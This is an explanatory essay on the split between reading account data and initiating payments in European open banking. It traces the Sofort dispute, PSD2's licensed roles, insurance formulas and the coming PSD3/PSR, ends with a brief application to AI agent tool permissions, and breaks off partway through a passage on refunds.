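# Read access and payment access in open banking, and what the split offers for AI agent permissions

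## Reading a bank account and paying from it: the basic distinction

Open banking lets a customer give an outside company access to a bank account. The company usually wants the account-holding bank to provide data, such as the balance and past transactions, or to make a payment from the account. Permission to obtain data is called read access. Permission to change something, which in open banking mostly means starting a payment, is called write access.

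European lawmakers turned this difference into two legal services in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), the second Payment Services Directive, or PSD2. An account information service shows customers consolidated information from their payment accounts. A payment initiation service sends the bank a payment order at the customer's request and never holds the money. (PSD2 also provides for a yes-or-no check on whether an account can cover a card payment.)

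### One customer, two companies

Suppose a customer in Britain links her current account to a budgeting app on Monday, and the app sorts her spending into categories. On Thursday she buys shoes for £80 and chooses at the shop's checkout to pay straight from her bank account instead of by card. Both times the company sends her to her bank to log in and approve, so the two events feel much the same to her.

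The app can get a lot of data. *Permissions & Data Clusters for AIS journeys* (2026), from Open Banking Limited, which publishes the British technical standard, lists the possible permissions. They cover balances, transactions, standing orders, direct debits, statements and saved payees, and can extend to the customer's legal name, address, telephone number and email address. Several permissions have a basic and a detailed version. For transactions, the basic version gives amounts, dates and references, and the detailed one adds who paid or received the money. A budgeting app has good reason to ask for the detailed version, since it can't tell groceries from rent without the payee.

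With a year of such records, a stranger could work out her employer, her salary, her landlord, her pharmacy and perhaps her religion. A dishonest app could sell this information. A thief who broke into the app's servers could phone her, posing as her bank, and quote her last three purchases to win her trust. The records also expose people who never agreed to share their data, such as the friend who pays her back for dinner. But neither the dishonest app nor the thief could order a payment with the permission she gave on Monday.

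At the checkout, by contrast, the shop typically relies on a payment company to deal with the bank. She consents to what Open Banking Limited (2021) described as a one-off payment "for a specific amount to a specific payee". The payment company learns whether the order went through, and it may ask the bank beforehand whether the account holds enough, but it gets no transaction history. The European Union directive also forbids such a company from asking for more data than the payment needs, or changing the amount or the payee.

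Suppose this company is dishonest, or someone has hacked it. It could write a false payee or an inflated price into the order before she sees it. Her bank would then show her the false details, and her protection is that she reads them. If she does, the thief is left with permission to pay £80 to a shoe shop. (A shop that takes the money and never sends the shoes is a separate problem, which no permission system catches.)

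### How the bank tells reading from paying

Her bank can treat the two companies differently because each reaches it through a programming interface, a set of requests in a fixed format that one program can send to another. With every request, the company sends an access token, a string of characters that the bank issues after the customer gives her approval. The token works only for the purposes the bank has tied to it. The customer can keep her password and other login credentials between herself and the bank.

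The sequence is nearly identical in the two British specifications, Open Banking Limited's *Account and Transaction API Profile* for reading and Open Banking Limited's *Payment Initiation API Profile* for paying:

1. The company lodges a record with the bank of what it claims the customer agreed to. For the app, that is a list of permissions, a range of dates and, if the parties want one, an end date. For the checkout it is the payment.
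2. The bank checks that the customer is who she says she is and shows her the record. She can accept or reject it as a whole but cannot strike out single items.
3. The bank issues the token.
4. The company uses the token to fetch the data or submit the order.

Two controls limit what the app can do. The first is the token's scope, a label for the kind of access it gives. The reading interface requires a token with the scope "accounts" and the paying interface one with the scope "payments", so the app's token does not open the paying interface. Open Banking Limited notes that there is no standard way to write a scope that means a certain sum on a certain date. The second control, the record from step 1, sets these finer limits, and on the reading side the bank must refuse any request that falls outside it. A payments scope without such a record would allow almost any payment. A design that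 borrowed only the division between reading and paying would therefore have only the coarser of the two controls.

In step 2 the bank often requires strong customer authentication. The European Union directive defines this as proof using two or more elements from three kinds: something only the user knows, something only the user possesses, and something the user is. The elements must be independent, so that stealing one does not make the other less secure. A password plus a code sent to the customer's phone is a familiar combination. *Third party providers*, a customer page from the British bank Cater Allen, describes such a code as part of consenting to outside access. Banks may skip the check in some cases, which again changes the distinction between reading and paying.

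Some companies use screen scraping instead of a programming interface. The company logs in with the customer's own credentials, and its software reads the web pages meant for her. The CFPB, the consumer finance regulator in the United States, described the practice in October 2024 as still common and risky, since customers hand over their passwords and the company can then collect data indiscriminately. The European Commission's definition, which Finextra reproduces, adds that the company can do this without identifying itself to the bank. The lack of identification is the bigger problem for separating reading from paying, because the bank believes it is dealing with the customer and has no reason to limit the company's rights. A budgeting app with her password can try anything she can, and only its own code, or a further check by the bank before a payment, restricts it to reading. Brett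 McDowell, as executive director of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, objected in 2017 that any method that lets an outsider "log in as if they were a consumer" endangers everyone involved.

### Why the two risks look different

A wrong payment has an amount, a date and a recipient, and returning the same sum can repair it, so European lawmakers could write a precise remedy. Under the European Union directive, the account-holding bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities. The customer has up to thirteen months to report the payment.

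Refunds have gaps, though, which depend on whether the payment is a push or a pull. In a push payment the payer's bank sends money on the payer's order, as with an ordinary bank transfer or the purchase of the shoes. In a pull payment the payee's bank collects the money from the payer's account, as with a direct debit for electricity. For direct debits in euros, the directive gives the payer eight weeks to demand the money back without giving a reason. Push payments have no such refund period. Once a customer has told a payment initiation company to go ahead, she cannot revoke the order on her own. If the order contained the wrong account number, the bank has in law executed it correctly and owes her only reasonable efforts to recover the money. A customer who approves a transfer to a swindler has, on the face of it, consented, which makes it hard to call the payment unauthorised.

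Leaked data lacks even this imperfect remedy. If the customer withdraws her consent, the bank will stop answering the app's requests, but that doesn't erase what the app has already copied. Cater Allen tells its customers that once an outside provider has consent and access, "we can't control how they'll use it". The directive limits the app to the service the customer asked for, but the bank can't see inside the app's servers to check. The harm may also come years later, with no specific sum lost and no good way to trace it to one leak among several.

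The two permissions also differ in how long they last. Permission to pay £80 ends when the payment goes through, but permission to read an account can last indefinitely, which is why Open Banking Limited makes the expiry date optional.

Read access can expose a customer to more risk than payment access, depending on how broad each permission is. Nobody can empty an account by looking at it, so a broad permission to pay carries a greater risk of sudden loss than any permission to read. But the customer in the example approved only one small payment, while giving the budgeting app an open-ended view of her financial life, so the app is arguably her larger exposure.

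The two kinds of access are not completely separate. Payment access reveals a little account information, since the payment company learns whether the money is there and whether the payment succeeded. Read access can help a thief, because a list of payees and a telephone number are useful for planning a fraudulent call.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, which are functions the developer has made available to the model, such as one that fetches recent transactions or one that submits a payment order. The agent's permissions are the tools it may call and the limits those tools enforce. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, with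 support for more than 12,000 financial institutions. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT cannot move money, pay bills or change account settings, so its access is roughly the same as the budgeting app's. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends giving an agent only the functions it needs, and notes that a tool for summarising a mailbox may need only to read the mail. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, on Android Developers, recommends tools that do one specific thing over powerful open-ended ones. Neither recommendation settles whether reading and acting should be granted separately, each with its own checks and its own party answerable for misuse, as they are in European banking law. Unlike a budgeting app, an agent can change what it does next because of text it reads, so restricting it to reading may achieve less than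 the same restriction does for the app.

### Four questions for every case

Countries and companies draw the line between reading an account and paying from it in different places, and sometimes do not draw one. Four questions make the cases comparable.

1. Who enforces the limit? The bank can refuse a payment order from the budgeting app whatever the app's owners intend. The rule against reselling her transactions depends on the app's own conduct, and on a regulator who may find out afterwards. A limit that the restricted party enforces on itself is worth much less than one that someone else enforces.

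2. What must someone prove before access begins? The customer may have to prove her identity to the bank, and the company may have to prove its own. Under the European Union directive the account information company identifies itself in every communication session and the payment company every time it initiates a payment. There is a further point that is easy to miss, namely whether the bank confirms with the customer what she agreed to or takes the company's word for it.

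3. What must the company satisfy in order to operate? In Britain the demands differ by service. According to the FCA's *Account information services (AIS) and payment initiation services (PIS)*, the financial regulator's page for firms, a company that only provides account information can register without any minimum capital. A company that initiates payments needs full authorisation and at least €50,000 in initial capital. Both must carry professional indemnity insurance.

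4. Who bears the loss? For payments there is at least a first address. In the FCA's *Account information and payment initiation services* (2017) the regulator tells consumers to claim an unauthorised payment back from their bank, even if they think a payment initiation service was involved. For a suspected breach of data protection law it refers them to the Information Commissioner's Office, which can investigate the company but does not pay refunds.

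## Sofort and Trustly: paying with the customer's own bank login before PSD2

Before PSD2, European banks had no general duty to give outside payment companies access to a customer's account. Sofort, a company from Gauting near Munich, got access by asking shoppers for their online-banking login and using it on their behalf. Trustly, in Sweden, also built a payment business on shoppers' bank logins. In Germany, the method led to years of dispute between Sofort and the banks.

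By then the business was large. Sofort, still called Payment Network AG, claimed in an early press release, *Innovatives Bezahlsystem aus Bayern erobert die Welt*, that about 7,500 online shops used its payment system, which dated from 2002. In *Payment Network sucht weiterhin Mitarbeiter*, it reported more than a million transactions a month for 2010.

### A Sofort payment, step by step

Suppose a shopper in Cologne buys a lamp online for €90.

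1. At the checkout she picks Sofort and names her bank. She does not register with Sofort, leave her account details on file or load a balance in advance.
2. Sofort's page asks for her PIN, the secret number that opens her online banking. Sofort's software passes it to the bank, and the bank sees a correct login and opens the account.
3. The software checks whether the account holds enough money and prepares a transfer of €90 to the shop.
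4. The bank asks for a TAN, a transaction number that approves one transfer and then expires. She types it into Sofort's page, the software forwards it, and the bank accepts the order.
5. Sofort immediately sends the shop a confirmation, and the shop can post the lamp. The money goes from her bank to the shop's bank without passing through Sofort.

The confirmation let the shop send goods without waiting for the transfer to arrive. In *Recommendations for "payment account access" services*, its 2013 comments to the European Central Bank (ECB), Sofort described itself as a messenger between buyer and seller. The confirmation covered only whether the account held enough money at the moment of the order and whether the order had reached the bank. Sofort could not see whether the bank then carried it out.

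### One login for reading and paying

Sofort used read access to check the customer's balance so that it could vouch for the payment, then used payment access to place the transfer, all within a few seconds. The German Banking Industry Committee, the joint body of the country's banking associations, wrote in its *Comments on the draft "Recommendations for payment account access services"* (2013) that such a company "gets full access to the user's account".

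A payment service that used the customer's bank login could reach accounts other than the one she paid from. One of the ECB's draft security recommendations for these services asked companies to look only at the account the customer had picked, where technically possible, and not at her savings or securities accounts. Sofort answered that some banks' systems might not distinguish between accounts, and that the rule should not shut down a service for that reason.

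The PIN and the TAN slightly separated read access from payment access. The PIN alone let someone view the account, while a transfer also needed a TAN, which worked only once. If the bank's method did not tie the TAN to a particular amount and payee, a dishonest company could have used it for a different transfer. The shopper thought of the transaction as a payment, but a company that kept her PIN could in principle continue reading the account until she changed it. It could not make another payment without asking her for another TAN.

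By its own account, Sofort did little with that power. It told the ECB that it stored the payer's name, account number and bank, and the payment's amount, date, reference, recipient and transaction number, all of which would appear on a bank statement anyway. The list does not include the PIN, the balance or past transactions. Sofort added that data protection law limited its checks to what the service needed, and that it offered no service that collected account data for the customer. All of this may well have been true, but it was up to Sofort's own software and the data protection authorities, not the bank, to enforce these limits.

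Companies that specialised in reading account data could also make payments. Sofort told the ECB that most account information services could start payments, and argued that those that could should follow the rules for payment services. American apps that collected bank passwords were in a similar position.

### The banks' objections

The ECB's draft required banks to distinguish account access by an outside company from access by the customer. The German Banking Industry Committee replied that a bank can't do this when both use the same credentials, and that the company should have to identify itself instead. It also pointed out a flaw in the draft's idea of strong authentication, which relied partly on something only the user knows. A customer who types her PIN into another company's page is no longer the only one who knows it.

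The banks' terms also told customers to keep their PIN and TAN secret, and the committee held that a customer who broke this rule was liable for any misuse. By paying this way, the shopper with the lamp had therefore breached her contract with her bank, which could hold the breach against her if money later went missing. The committee wanted companies such as Sofort to sign contracts with the banks that would make the companies liable for damage caused by their service, commit them to the banks' level of security and divide the computing costs added by their transactions.

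The European Banking Federation (EBF) feared that outside companies would request more data than a payment needs. It insisted that these companies be supervised, arguing that many of the draft's recommendations would otherwise mean little.

The German committee also proposed technical solutions. One was to send the shopper to her own bank's site to enter her codes, as several European payment schemes already did. Another was to use the interface that German banks already offered to banking software. That interface could identify the outside company and limit it to the transactions it required. The committee said that companies that start payments should be allowed to do only that, with no access to the customer's stock holdings, and that companies that collect account information should not be allowed to start payments. It wanted contracts to enforce these limits where technology could not.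 So the German banks, whom Sofort accused of using security as a pretext, were asking in 2013 for much the same division between reading and paying that the EU later made law.

### Sofort's reply

Sofort saw the dispute as one about competition. Banks jointly owned rival payment services, iDEAL in the Netherlands and giropay in Germany, and they also decided whose software could access an account. Sofort told the ECB that Dutch banks had taken a joint position that their customers must not use independent services, and that German banks had taken a similar position. Each of the banks' security proposals could also be used to shut Sofort out. If Sofort had to identify itself, banks could recognise and block it. If it needed a contract, they could refuse to sign. If outside services had separate credentials, banks could forbid the use of the ordinary ones. Sofort quoted Joaquín Almunia, then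 the European Commission's vice-president for competition, who wanted standards "not used as a pretext to hinder competition and block innovative products".

Sofort also defended its security record, calling services like its own one of the safest ways to pay online and comparing them favourably with credit cards and their high fraud rates. It wrote that banks, when challenged, could not show any added risk that would justify a ban. Sofort gave no loss figures of its own and was not a neutral source. Even a spotless record would have answered only half the objection, because a low rate of fraudulent payments doesn't show what a company has seen or copied.

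One of its arguments holds up better. The draft would have required outside companies to let customers set spending limits. Sofort replied that the limit belongs at the bank, where it applies to every route into the account and outside companies can't get around it. That is right for payments, but online banking had no comparable limit on reading account data, so Sofort's reply did not resolve the banks' complaint about full access.

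The banks and Sofort disagreed about identification more than they needed to. If a company logged in without identifying itself, the bank could not tell the customer afterwards who had been in her account, and Sofort had no good answer to this. But Sofort had good reason to fear that banks would block it if it identified itself, because their joint terms already forbade customers to use it. Requiring companies to identify themselves would be fair to Sofort only if banks also had to let them in, and PSD2 later imposed both duties.

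### The ECB's recommendations of 2014

The ECB was working through the European Forum on the Security of Retail Payments (SecuRe Pay), in which European supervisors and central banks cooperated. The ECB's *Outcome of the public consultation "Recommendations for “payment account access” services"* lists thirty responses to the draft recommendations. Most came from banks and banking associations, but Sofort and Trustly also responded.

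The forum agreed with the banks on the main point. The Fine Print (2014), a blog on financial regulation, summarised the position the ECB published in March 2014: customers would no longer be able to let an outside service use their bank login, whether to check a balance or to make a payment. The final text, published in May, called for a common European standard that would allow strong customer authentication without giving the outside company the bank's credentials, as quoted by Out-Law (2014), the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons.

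The recommendations also called on outside companies to cut off inactive sessions, limit wrong login attempts, keep payments traceable and protect sensitive payment data. Banks were to answer authentication requests around the clock, within maximum response times set by the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator. This partly addressed Sofort's complaint, because a bank with no deadline could obstruct a competitor by responding slowly. The ECB also wrote that nobody should read its text as a warning against the established companies, which in its view filled a gap.

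Sofort did not have to change its method at once. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB recommendations for security of payment account access services* (2014) describes the recommendations as minimum expectations, and they depended on a standard that did not yet exist. Regulation Tomorrow's *Outcome of EU consultation on security of payment account access services* (2014) reports that the forum wanted the standard finished after PSD2 entered into force but before member states had to write the directive into national law, so that all its recommendations could apply together. The end of password sharing therefore depended on PSD2, which the EU did not adopt until late 2015.

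### The case against the banks' terms

Meanwhile, the banks' rule against customers using their PIN and TAN in payment systems outside the banks had run into problems under competition law. The rule was part of the "Special Conditions for Online Banking", which the associations in the German Banking Industry Committee had jointly agreed and recommended to their members. All banks in Germany used these conditions.

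On 5 July 2016 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, declared the clause illegal under German and European law. In *Restriction of online payment services by German banking industry in violation of competition law* (2016), the authority accepted that banks had a justified interest in secure online banking, but found that the clause was not a necessary part of any consistent security concept and held back cheaper competitors. The finding concerned the banks' ban on all outside payment services, however careful. The authority did not hold that giving one's PIN to another company was safe.

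The decision changed little at first, because the Bundeskartellamt only declared the clause illegal and, at the parties' request, suspended immediate enforcement. Jens Lütcke, Sofort's chief executive, said in a statement carried by FF News' *PSD2 ruling* that he hoped the verdict would lead to cooperation with the banks. AltAssets reported that the banks were considering a lawsuit, and they then appealed. Out-Law quotes their defence of the clause, in which they called the PIN and TAN "keys" that a stranger could use to access account data as well as to make fraudulent payments.

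In January 2019, the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf rejected the appeal and confirmed that the terms had broken competition law. BdB, BVR and DSGV (2019), the associations of Germany's private, cooperative and savings banks, said in a joint statement that they disagreed with the court and would consider going to the Federal Court of Justice once they had the written reasons. The associations had supplied the terms to their members in 2009, and the banks had used them until January 2018, when PSD2 began to apply.

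### Sofort as the only free way to pay

The banks' terms were also decisive in a case against a German flight booking portal that let customers pay free of charge only through Sofort. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations brought the case. German law voids a charge for using a particular means of payment if the consumer has no common and reasonable free alternative. On 18 July 2017 the Federal Court of Justice held that Sofort, as the only free option, did not meet that test. Forderungsmanagement professionell's *Zahlungssysteme bei Verstoß gegen Banken-AGB unzumutbar* (2017), a notice in a debt-collection journal, attributes the result to the breach of the banks' terms, because a merchant could not reasonably expect customers to break their contract with the bank to avoid a fee. According to Mondaq, the court added that Sofort's business model was itself permitted.

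In the summer of 2017, Sofort could lawfully offer its service, but the banks' terms still banned customers from using it, even though the competition authority had declared that ban illegal. The court made sure customers had another free way to pay, so they didn't have to judge whether their bank's terms were valid before typing in a PIN.

### PSD2's transitional protection

In 2017, while Germany was writing PSD2 into national law, the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, took up an old complaint from the banks. According to a paper of the Bundestag, the lower house, the Bundesrat wanted banks to be able to see whether a payment initiation service or the customer was accessing the account. It asked whether the law should expressly require separate credentials and separate technical routes for the two, and suggested similar protection for account information services. The banks had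 been wary of separate credentials in 2013, when the German Banking Industry Committee warned that issuing every customer a second security device would confuse people and cost more than banks could afford.

Article 115 of PSD2 protected companies that had been starting payments or collecting account information before 12 January 2016. During the transition, member states could not forbid them to continue the same activities in their territory under the rules that had applied until then. The article also addressed the obstruction Sofort had complained of, by providing that a bank that did not yet meet the new technical standards for secure communication could not use its lack of readiness to block outside services. Those standards began to apply in September 2019, so companies could go on entering accounts in the old way for more than a year and a half after PSD2 took effect.

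Sofort remained an ordinary checkout option after the dispute. In a later case, the Federal Court of Justice allowed merchants to charge customers extra for paying by Sofort or PayPal, as the law firm CMS describes in its article *BGH*.

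## PSD2's three licensed roles: viewing accounts, initiating payments and confirming funds

PSD2 addressed the dispute between Sofort and the German banks by giving each side a duty. A customer may use account information and payment initiation services on any payment account she can access online, and her bank may not require the company providing them to sign a contract with it first. In return, the company must identify itself to the bank. The directive also split what Sofort had done with a single login into separate roles, each with its own limits on what a company may learn and do.

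### What each role allows

The budgeting app has the account information role. It may fetch data only on the payment accounts the customer has designated and their transactions. The European Union directive defines a payment account as one used for making payments, so it gives the app no right to data on her pension or shares.

The checkout company has the payment initiation role. It sends the bank a payment order, and the bank must then give the company all the information it has about the payment's progress, which Sofort could not see.

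Funds confirmation is for companies that issue payment cards but don't hold the customer's account. Suppose a customer uses such a card, linked to her current account at an ordinary bank, to buy €60 of groceries. The card company will collect the money later, so it may ask the bank whether the account can cover the purchase. The bank must immediately answer yes or no, without stating the balance. The customer must already have agreed to this with both the card company and the bank, and her agreement with the bank must name the card company. The bank may not reserve the €60 because of the request, so a "yes" doesn't guarantee that the money will still be there when the card company collects it.

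The card company may ask the bank only whether the account can cover a card payment that the customer has actually started. Without this limit, the company could work out the balance. Ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the range, would reveal any balance below €1,024 to the nearest euro. The bank cannot see whether the customer is really making a payment, so it could detect this only from an unusual series of requests. The customer can also ask the bank which company inquired and what the bank answered.

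| Role under PSD2 | May receive | May do | Must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account information | Balances and transactions of the designated payment accounts | Collect the data and show it to the customer in one place | Request sensitive payment data, such as login credentials; use the data for anything but the service she asked for |
| Payment initiation | Information on the order and on its execution | Send the bank a payment order at her request | Hold her money; change the amount, the payee or any other feature; store sensitive payment data; ask for data the payment does not need |
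| Funds confirmation | Yes or no | Ask whether the account covers a card payment she has started | Store the answer or use it for anything but that payment |

### Getting in

A company that wants to initiate payments needs authorisation as a payment institution from the authority in its home country. The company must submit a business plan with a three-year budget, a security policy with a risk assessment, and a description of how it handles incidents and restricts access to sensitive data. It must also name its directors and large shareholders, and the authority must refuse the application if it is not satisfied that those shareholders are suitable. The company must start with at least €50,000 in capital and never hold less.

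A company that only provides account information registers instead, and needs no minimum capital. It files much of the same paperwork, including the security policy, but not the proof of capital, the plan for safeguarding customers' money or the description of controls against money laundering. Those omissions are reasonable for a company that never handles customers' money. It also doesn't have to identify its large shareholders, which is harder to defend. A criminal who bought a payment initiation company would still need customers to approve his payments, but one who bought a budgeting app would get the financial histories of all its users at once. The directive does not require anyone to check him first unless he also becomes a director.

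Funds confirmation has no licence of its own. It comes with the business of issuing cards, for which a payment institution needs €125,000 in capital. This is the highest capital requirement of the three roles, although funds confirmation reveals the least about the account. The requirement is higher because card issuers do much more than ask yes-or-no questions about funds.

Companies that offer only payment initiation, only account information, or both do not have to calculate ongoing own funds. Own funds are a company's own capital, which absorbs its losses, and for other payment institutions the requirement grows with the business. One of the directive's three methods starts at 4% of average monthly payments. Under this method, an ordinary payment institution that executes €40 million of payments a year, or about €3.3 million a month, would need roughly €133,000. A payment initiation company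 with the same volume needs only its €50,000 of initial capital. According to PSD2's preamble, lawmakers thought own funds disproportionate for such companies because they do not hold clients' money, and required insurance instead.

PSD2 exempts purely technical suppliers from licensing, but not if they provide account information or payment initiation services. A company that offers either service, including through an AI assistant, therefore cannot avoid a licence by calling itself a software supplier.

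### Pricing the two risks

The insurance covers different things for the two services. A payment initiation company insures against its liability for payments that were unauthorised or went wrong. An account information company insures against claims from the bank or the customer over unauthorised or fraudulent access to account data, or misuse of it. The minimum cover comes from a formula in the EBA's *Guidelines on the criteria on how to stipulate the minimum monetary amount* (2017), which adds three amounts:

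minimum cover per year = risk profile + type of activity + size of activity

The risk profile consists of the refund requests the company received in the past twelve months plus an amount for the number of payments it initiated or accounts it accessed. The type of activity component is zero for a company that offers only one of the two services and has no other business. The size of activity depends on the total value of payments for a payment initiation company, and on the number of customers for an account information company.

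Most of these amounts come from percentages applied in slices, as with income tax. For the number of payments or accounts, the formula adds 40% of the first 10,000, 25% of the next 90,000, 10% of the next 900,000, 5% of the next nine million and 0.025% of the rest, and treats the total as euros.

Suppose that last year a checkout company initiated 500,000 payments worth €40 million in total, and a budgeting app accessed 500,000 accounts belonging to 250,000 customers. Each company received refund requests totalling €20,000.

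| Part of the formula | Checkout company | Budgeting app |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Number of payments or accounts | €66,500 | €66,500 |
| Type of activity | €0 | €0 |
| Size of activity | €982,500 | €19,015 |
| Minimum cover | €1,069,000 | €105,515 |

The checkout company and the app both get 4,000 + 22,500 + 40,000 = 66,500 for the number of payments or accounts, but their amounts for size of activity differ. For the checkout company, the formula takes 40% of the first €500,000 of payments, 25% of the next €500,000, 10% of the next €4 million, 5% of the next €5 million and 0.025% of the remaining €30 million, or 200,000 + 125,000 + 400,000 + 250,000 + 7,500. For the app, it applies the same percentages to the number of customers: 40% of the first 100, 25% of the next 9,900, 10% of the next 90,000 and 5% of the remaining 150,000, or 40 + 2,475 + 9,000 + 7,500.

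The checkout company needs about ten times as much insurance cover as the app. The app holds a record of each customer's income and spending, and its minimum cover works out at 42 cents per customer. I would not read this as a measured estimate of the harm, because the formula uses the number of customers as if it were a sum of money. The EBA admitted in its final report that it had little data on insurance costs or refund requests because the services were so new.

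The formula also gives odd results for new and very large companies. A new company that offers no forecasts gets €50,000 for each of three items, or €150,000, whichever of the two services it provides. Read literally, this means an app with no customers yet needs more cover than the established one with 250,000 customers. For very large companies the amount barely grows, because the EBA cut the rate on the top slice from 2.5% in its draft to 0.025% in the final version after companies complained. A company that initiates €1 billion of payments a year has a size amount of about €1.2 million, compared with about €25.7 million at the draft rate.

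Banks that offer the same services do not need this insurance, and some respondents told the EBA that the exemption put newcomers at a disadvantage. The EBA replied that its mandate covered only the newcomers, and that other payment institutions face capital and safeguarding rules that do not fully apply to the newcomers.

### Who can catch a breach

Once a company has its licence, PSD2's conduct rules apply, and some are much easier to enforce than others.

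The ban on holding the customer's money is easy to enforce because the money goes from her bank to the payee's bank. A company that routed it through its own account would be providing a different payment service, which would require another licence and keeping customers' money separate from its own.

The ban on changing the amount or the payee is more weakly enforced, because it relies on the customer reading the order before she approves it.

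The rule that a company may use data only for the service the customer requested is the hardest to enforce, because the customer's bank cannot see inside the company's servers and a supervisor usually inspects them only after the data has been used.

Despite the fight over Sofort, the rule on login credentials is not entirely clear. The company must ensure that "other parties" cannot get at them, and must transmit them through safe channels. The second requirement implies that credentials may pass through the company, so the directive's wording did not plainly outlaw Sofort's method. It did end the anonymity by requiring the company to identify itself.

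The bank can refuse a company access only for objective reasons, backed by evidence, that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must tell the customer, immediately report the incident to the authority, and restore access once the reason no longer applies. These conditions stop a bank from using vague security worries to keep out a competitor.

### How the bank's software recognises a role

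The directive leaves the details of identification to technical standards, which the European Commission adopted in November 2017 as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389. Under these standards, a company's software identifies the company to the bank by presenting a qualified certificate, a digital document signed by a supervised issuer. The certificate names the company, the authority that licensed or registered it, and which of four roles it holds. The roles are keeping payment accounts, initiating payments, providing account information, and issuing cards, and a company can hold more than one.

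When the budgeting app connects, the bank's software checks that the app's certificate is genuine and still valid, then reads the role listed in it. If the app has only the account information role and sends a payment order, the bank can reject the order before involving the customer. The app cannot give itself another role, because altering the certificate would invalidate the issuer's signature.

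The separation between reading and paying is therefore easier to enforce than the rule on data use, because the bank can check each request against a role that someone else has confirmed. The bank will refuse a request outside the app's role even if it comes from a bug in the app or a thief who has taken over its servers.

The certificate shows only what the company may do in general. The access token and the consent record have to cover the specific customer, accounts and payment. A thief who stole a payment initiation company's certificate and its keys would look like a licensed company until someone revoked the certificate, but would still need customers' approval.

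### Where the separation leaks

A payment initiation company learns more about a customer as it handles more of her orders. If a thousand shops use the same company, it handles her payments for shoes in March, medicine in April and train tickets in May, each with a payee, an amount and a date. It never asks the bank for her history, but it builds up part of that history from its own records. The directive forbids it to store or use data for anything beyond the payment service, but compliance again depends on the company's own conduct.

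The larger gap is that PSD2 lets one company hold permission both to view accounts and to initiate payments, and one certificate can carry both roles. The combination has good uses. For example, an app can detect that a customer's current account is about to go overdrawn and offer a transfer from another account.

It also weakens her main protection against a false payment order, which is reading the order before she approves it. Suppose a dishonest employee of such a company sees from her transactions that she pays €850 to Harbour Lettings on the first of each month. He can prepare a familiar-looking order for €850 on that day to a company called Harbour Letting Services. Without read access, he would have to guess these details. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer a check of the payee's name. This would flag an account whose holder's name differs from the one on the order,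 but not an account that really belongs to Harbour Letting Services.

When one company both views accounts and initiates payments, the bank receives two lawful kinds of request and cannot tell whether the company used information from the first to make the second. PSD2 deals with this combination mainly by allowing the company to use account information only for the information service, and by requiring insurance. The EBA's formula calculates the cover for each service and adds the two, so a company with the figures of both examples would need €1,174,515. The formula adds no cover for the risk that each permission makes the other more dangerous.

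### The replacement: PSD3 and the PSR

In June 2023 the European Commission proposed to replace PSD2 with two laws. PSD3 is a directive on who may get a licence. The PSR is a regulation on how licensed companies must behave, and it applies in every member state without national legislation. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement in November 2025.

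The Council adopted its formal positions on 29 October 2026, though the Commission gives the date as 28 October. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that Parliament's economic affairs committee has since backed the PSR by 45 votes to two and PSD3 by 43 to two. It also reports that the full Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026. At this stage Parliament can reject or amend the texts only with an absolute majority of its members, so approval looks likely.

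The PSR enters into force 20 days after publication and applies 21 months later. Member states have the same 21 months to write PSD3 into national law. If publication falls between mid-January and the end of March 2027, most of the open banking changes would start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029, and PSD2's rules would govern access until then. According to Mondaq's *The Third Payment Services Directive And Payment Services Regulation*, companies with a PSD2 authorisation must file new information within 27 months of entry into force or face suspension.

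The compromise text of April 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps account information and payment initiation as separate services. It spells out what the bank must provide for each:

- An account information company gets the account number, the holder's name, the currencies, the balance and the transactions, including pending ones if the customer can already see them online. It may fetch data when she is not using the app, provided that it has made her aware of this beforehand.
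- A payment initiation company can place single payments, future-dated payments, standing orders and payments to several payees. Before the payment it can see the account number, the holder's name and the currencies, and it can ask whether the account holds enough. The bank may take other pending orders into account when it confirms that a payment will go through, but may not reveal them.

Payment initiation therefore becomes broader in both the payments it allows and the information it shares. A standing order is a lasting permission, unlike a one-off payment. The company also learns whose account it is before any money moves, though it still can't see the balance or transaction history.

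The text's chapter on open banking covers only account information and payment initiation. Under it, payment initiation companies get the yes-or-no answer on whether funds are available, and card issuers have no role.

Under the text, banks also may not verify the consent a customer gave to either kind of company, and requiring such a check is a prohibited obstacle. The reason is again that a bank could use the extra step to discourage customers from using a competitor. The customer still has to prove her identity to the bank, but the bank no longer checks whether a company has overstated what she agreed to share.

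The bank must give her a dashboard instead. It lists each company with continuing access, the account, the purpose, the kinds of data, how long the consent lasts and the dates on which the company fetched data. One-off payments do not appear. The bank gets most of this information from the company and passes on only what it receives, so a dishonest company could describe its access as narrower than it is. The dates of access are the most useful entry, because a customer who stopped using a budgeting app last year can see whether it still collects her data.

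When a customer withdraws access, the company must stop using her data and delete it, though not in the first 48 hours, when she can change her mind. PSD2's article on account information does not explicitly require deletion.

For payments, the text moves spending limits to the bank, where Sofort said in 2013 that they belonged. Banks must let customers set a maximum amount, for each payment or for a period, and must refuse any order that exceeds it. If a customer raises the limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours, unless she has changed or switched off the delay. Reading has no equivalent setting. On the dashboard, she can end or restore a company's access, but she cannot limit it to the last three months or hide payments to her doctor.

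## Who bears the loss under PSD2 when access is misused

PSD2 sets out in detail who must return the money after a wrong payment, but it has no comparable procedure for leaked account data. Suppose a customer finds that her bank sent €800 to a stranger after receiving an order through a payment initiation company that she never approved.

### Refund first, recourse afterwards

The European Union directive takes her case through four steps.

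1. Under Article 71 she reports the payment to her own bank, without undue delay once she notices it. She does not have to contact the initiation company, or even know that one was involved. The thirteen-month limit on reporting does not apply if the bank failed to give her the required information about the payment.
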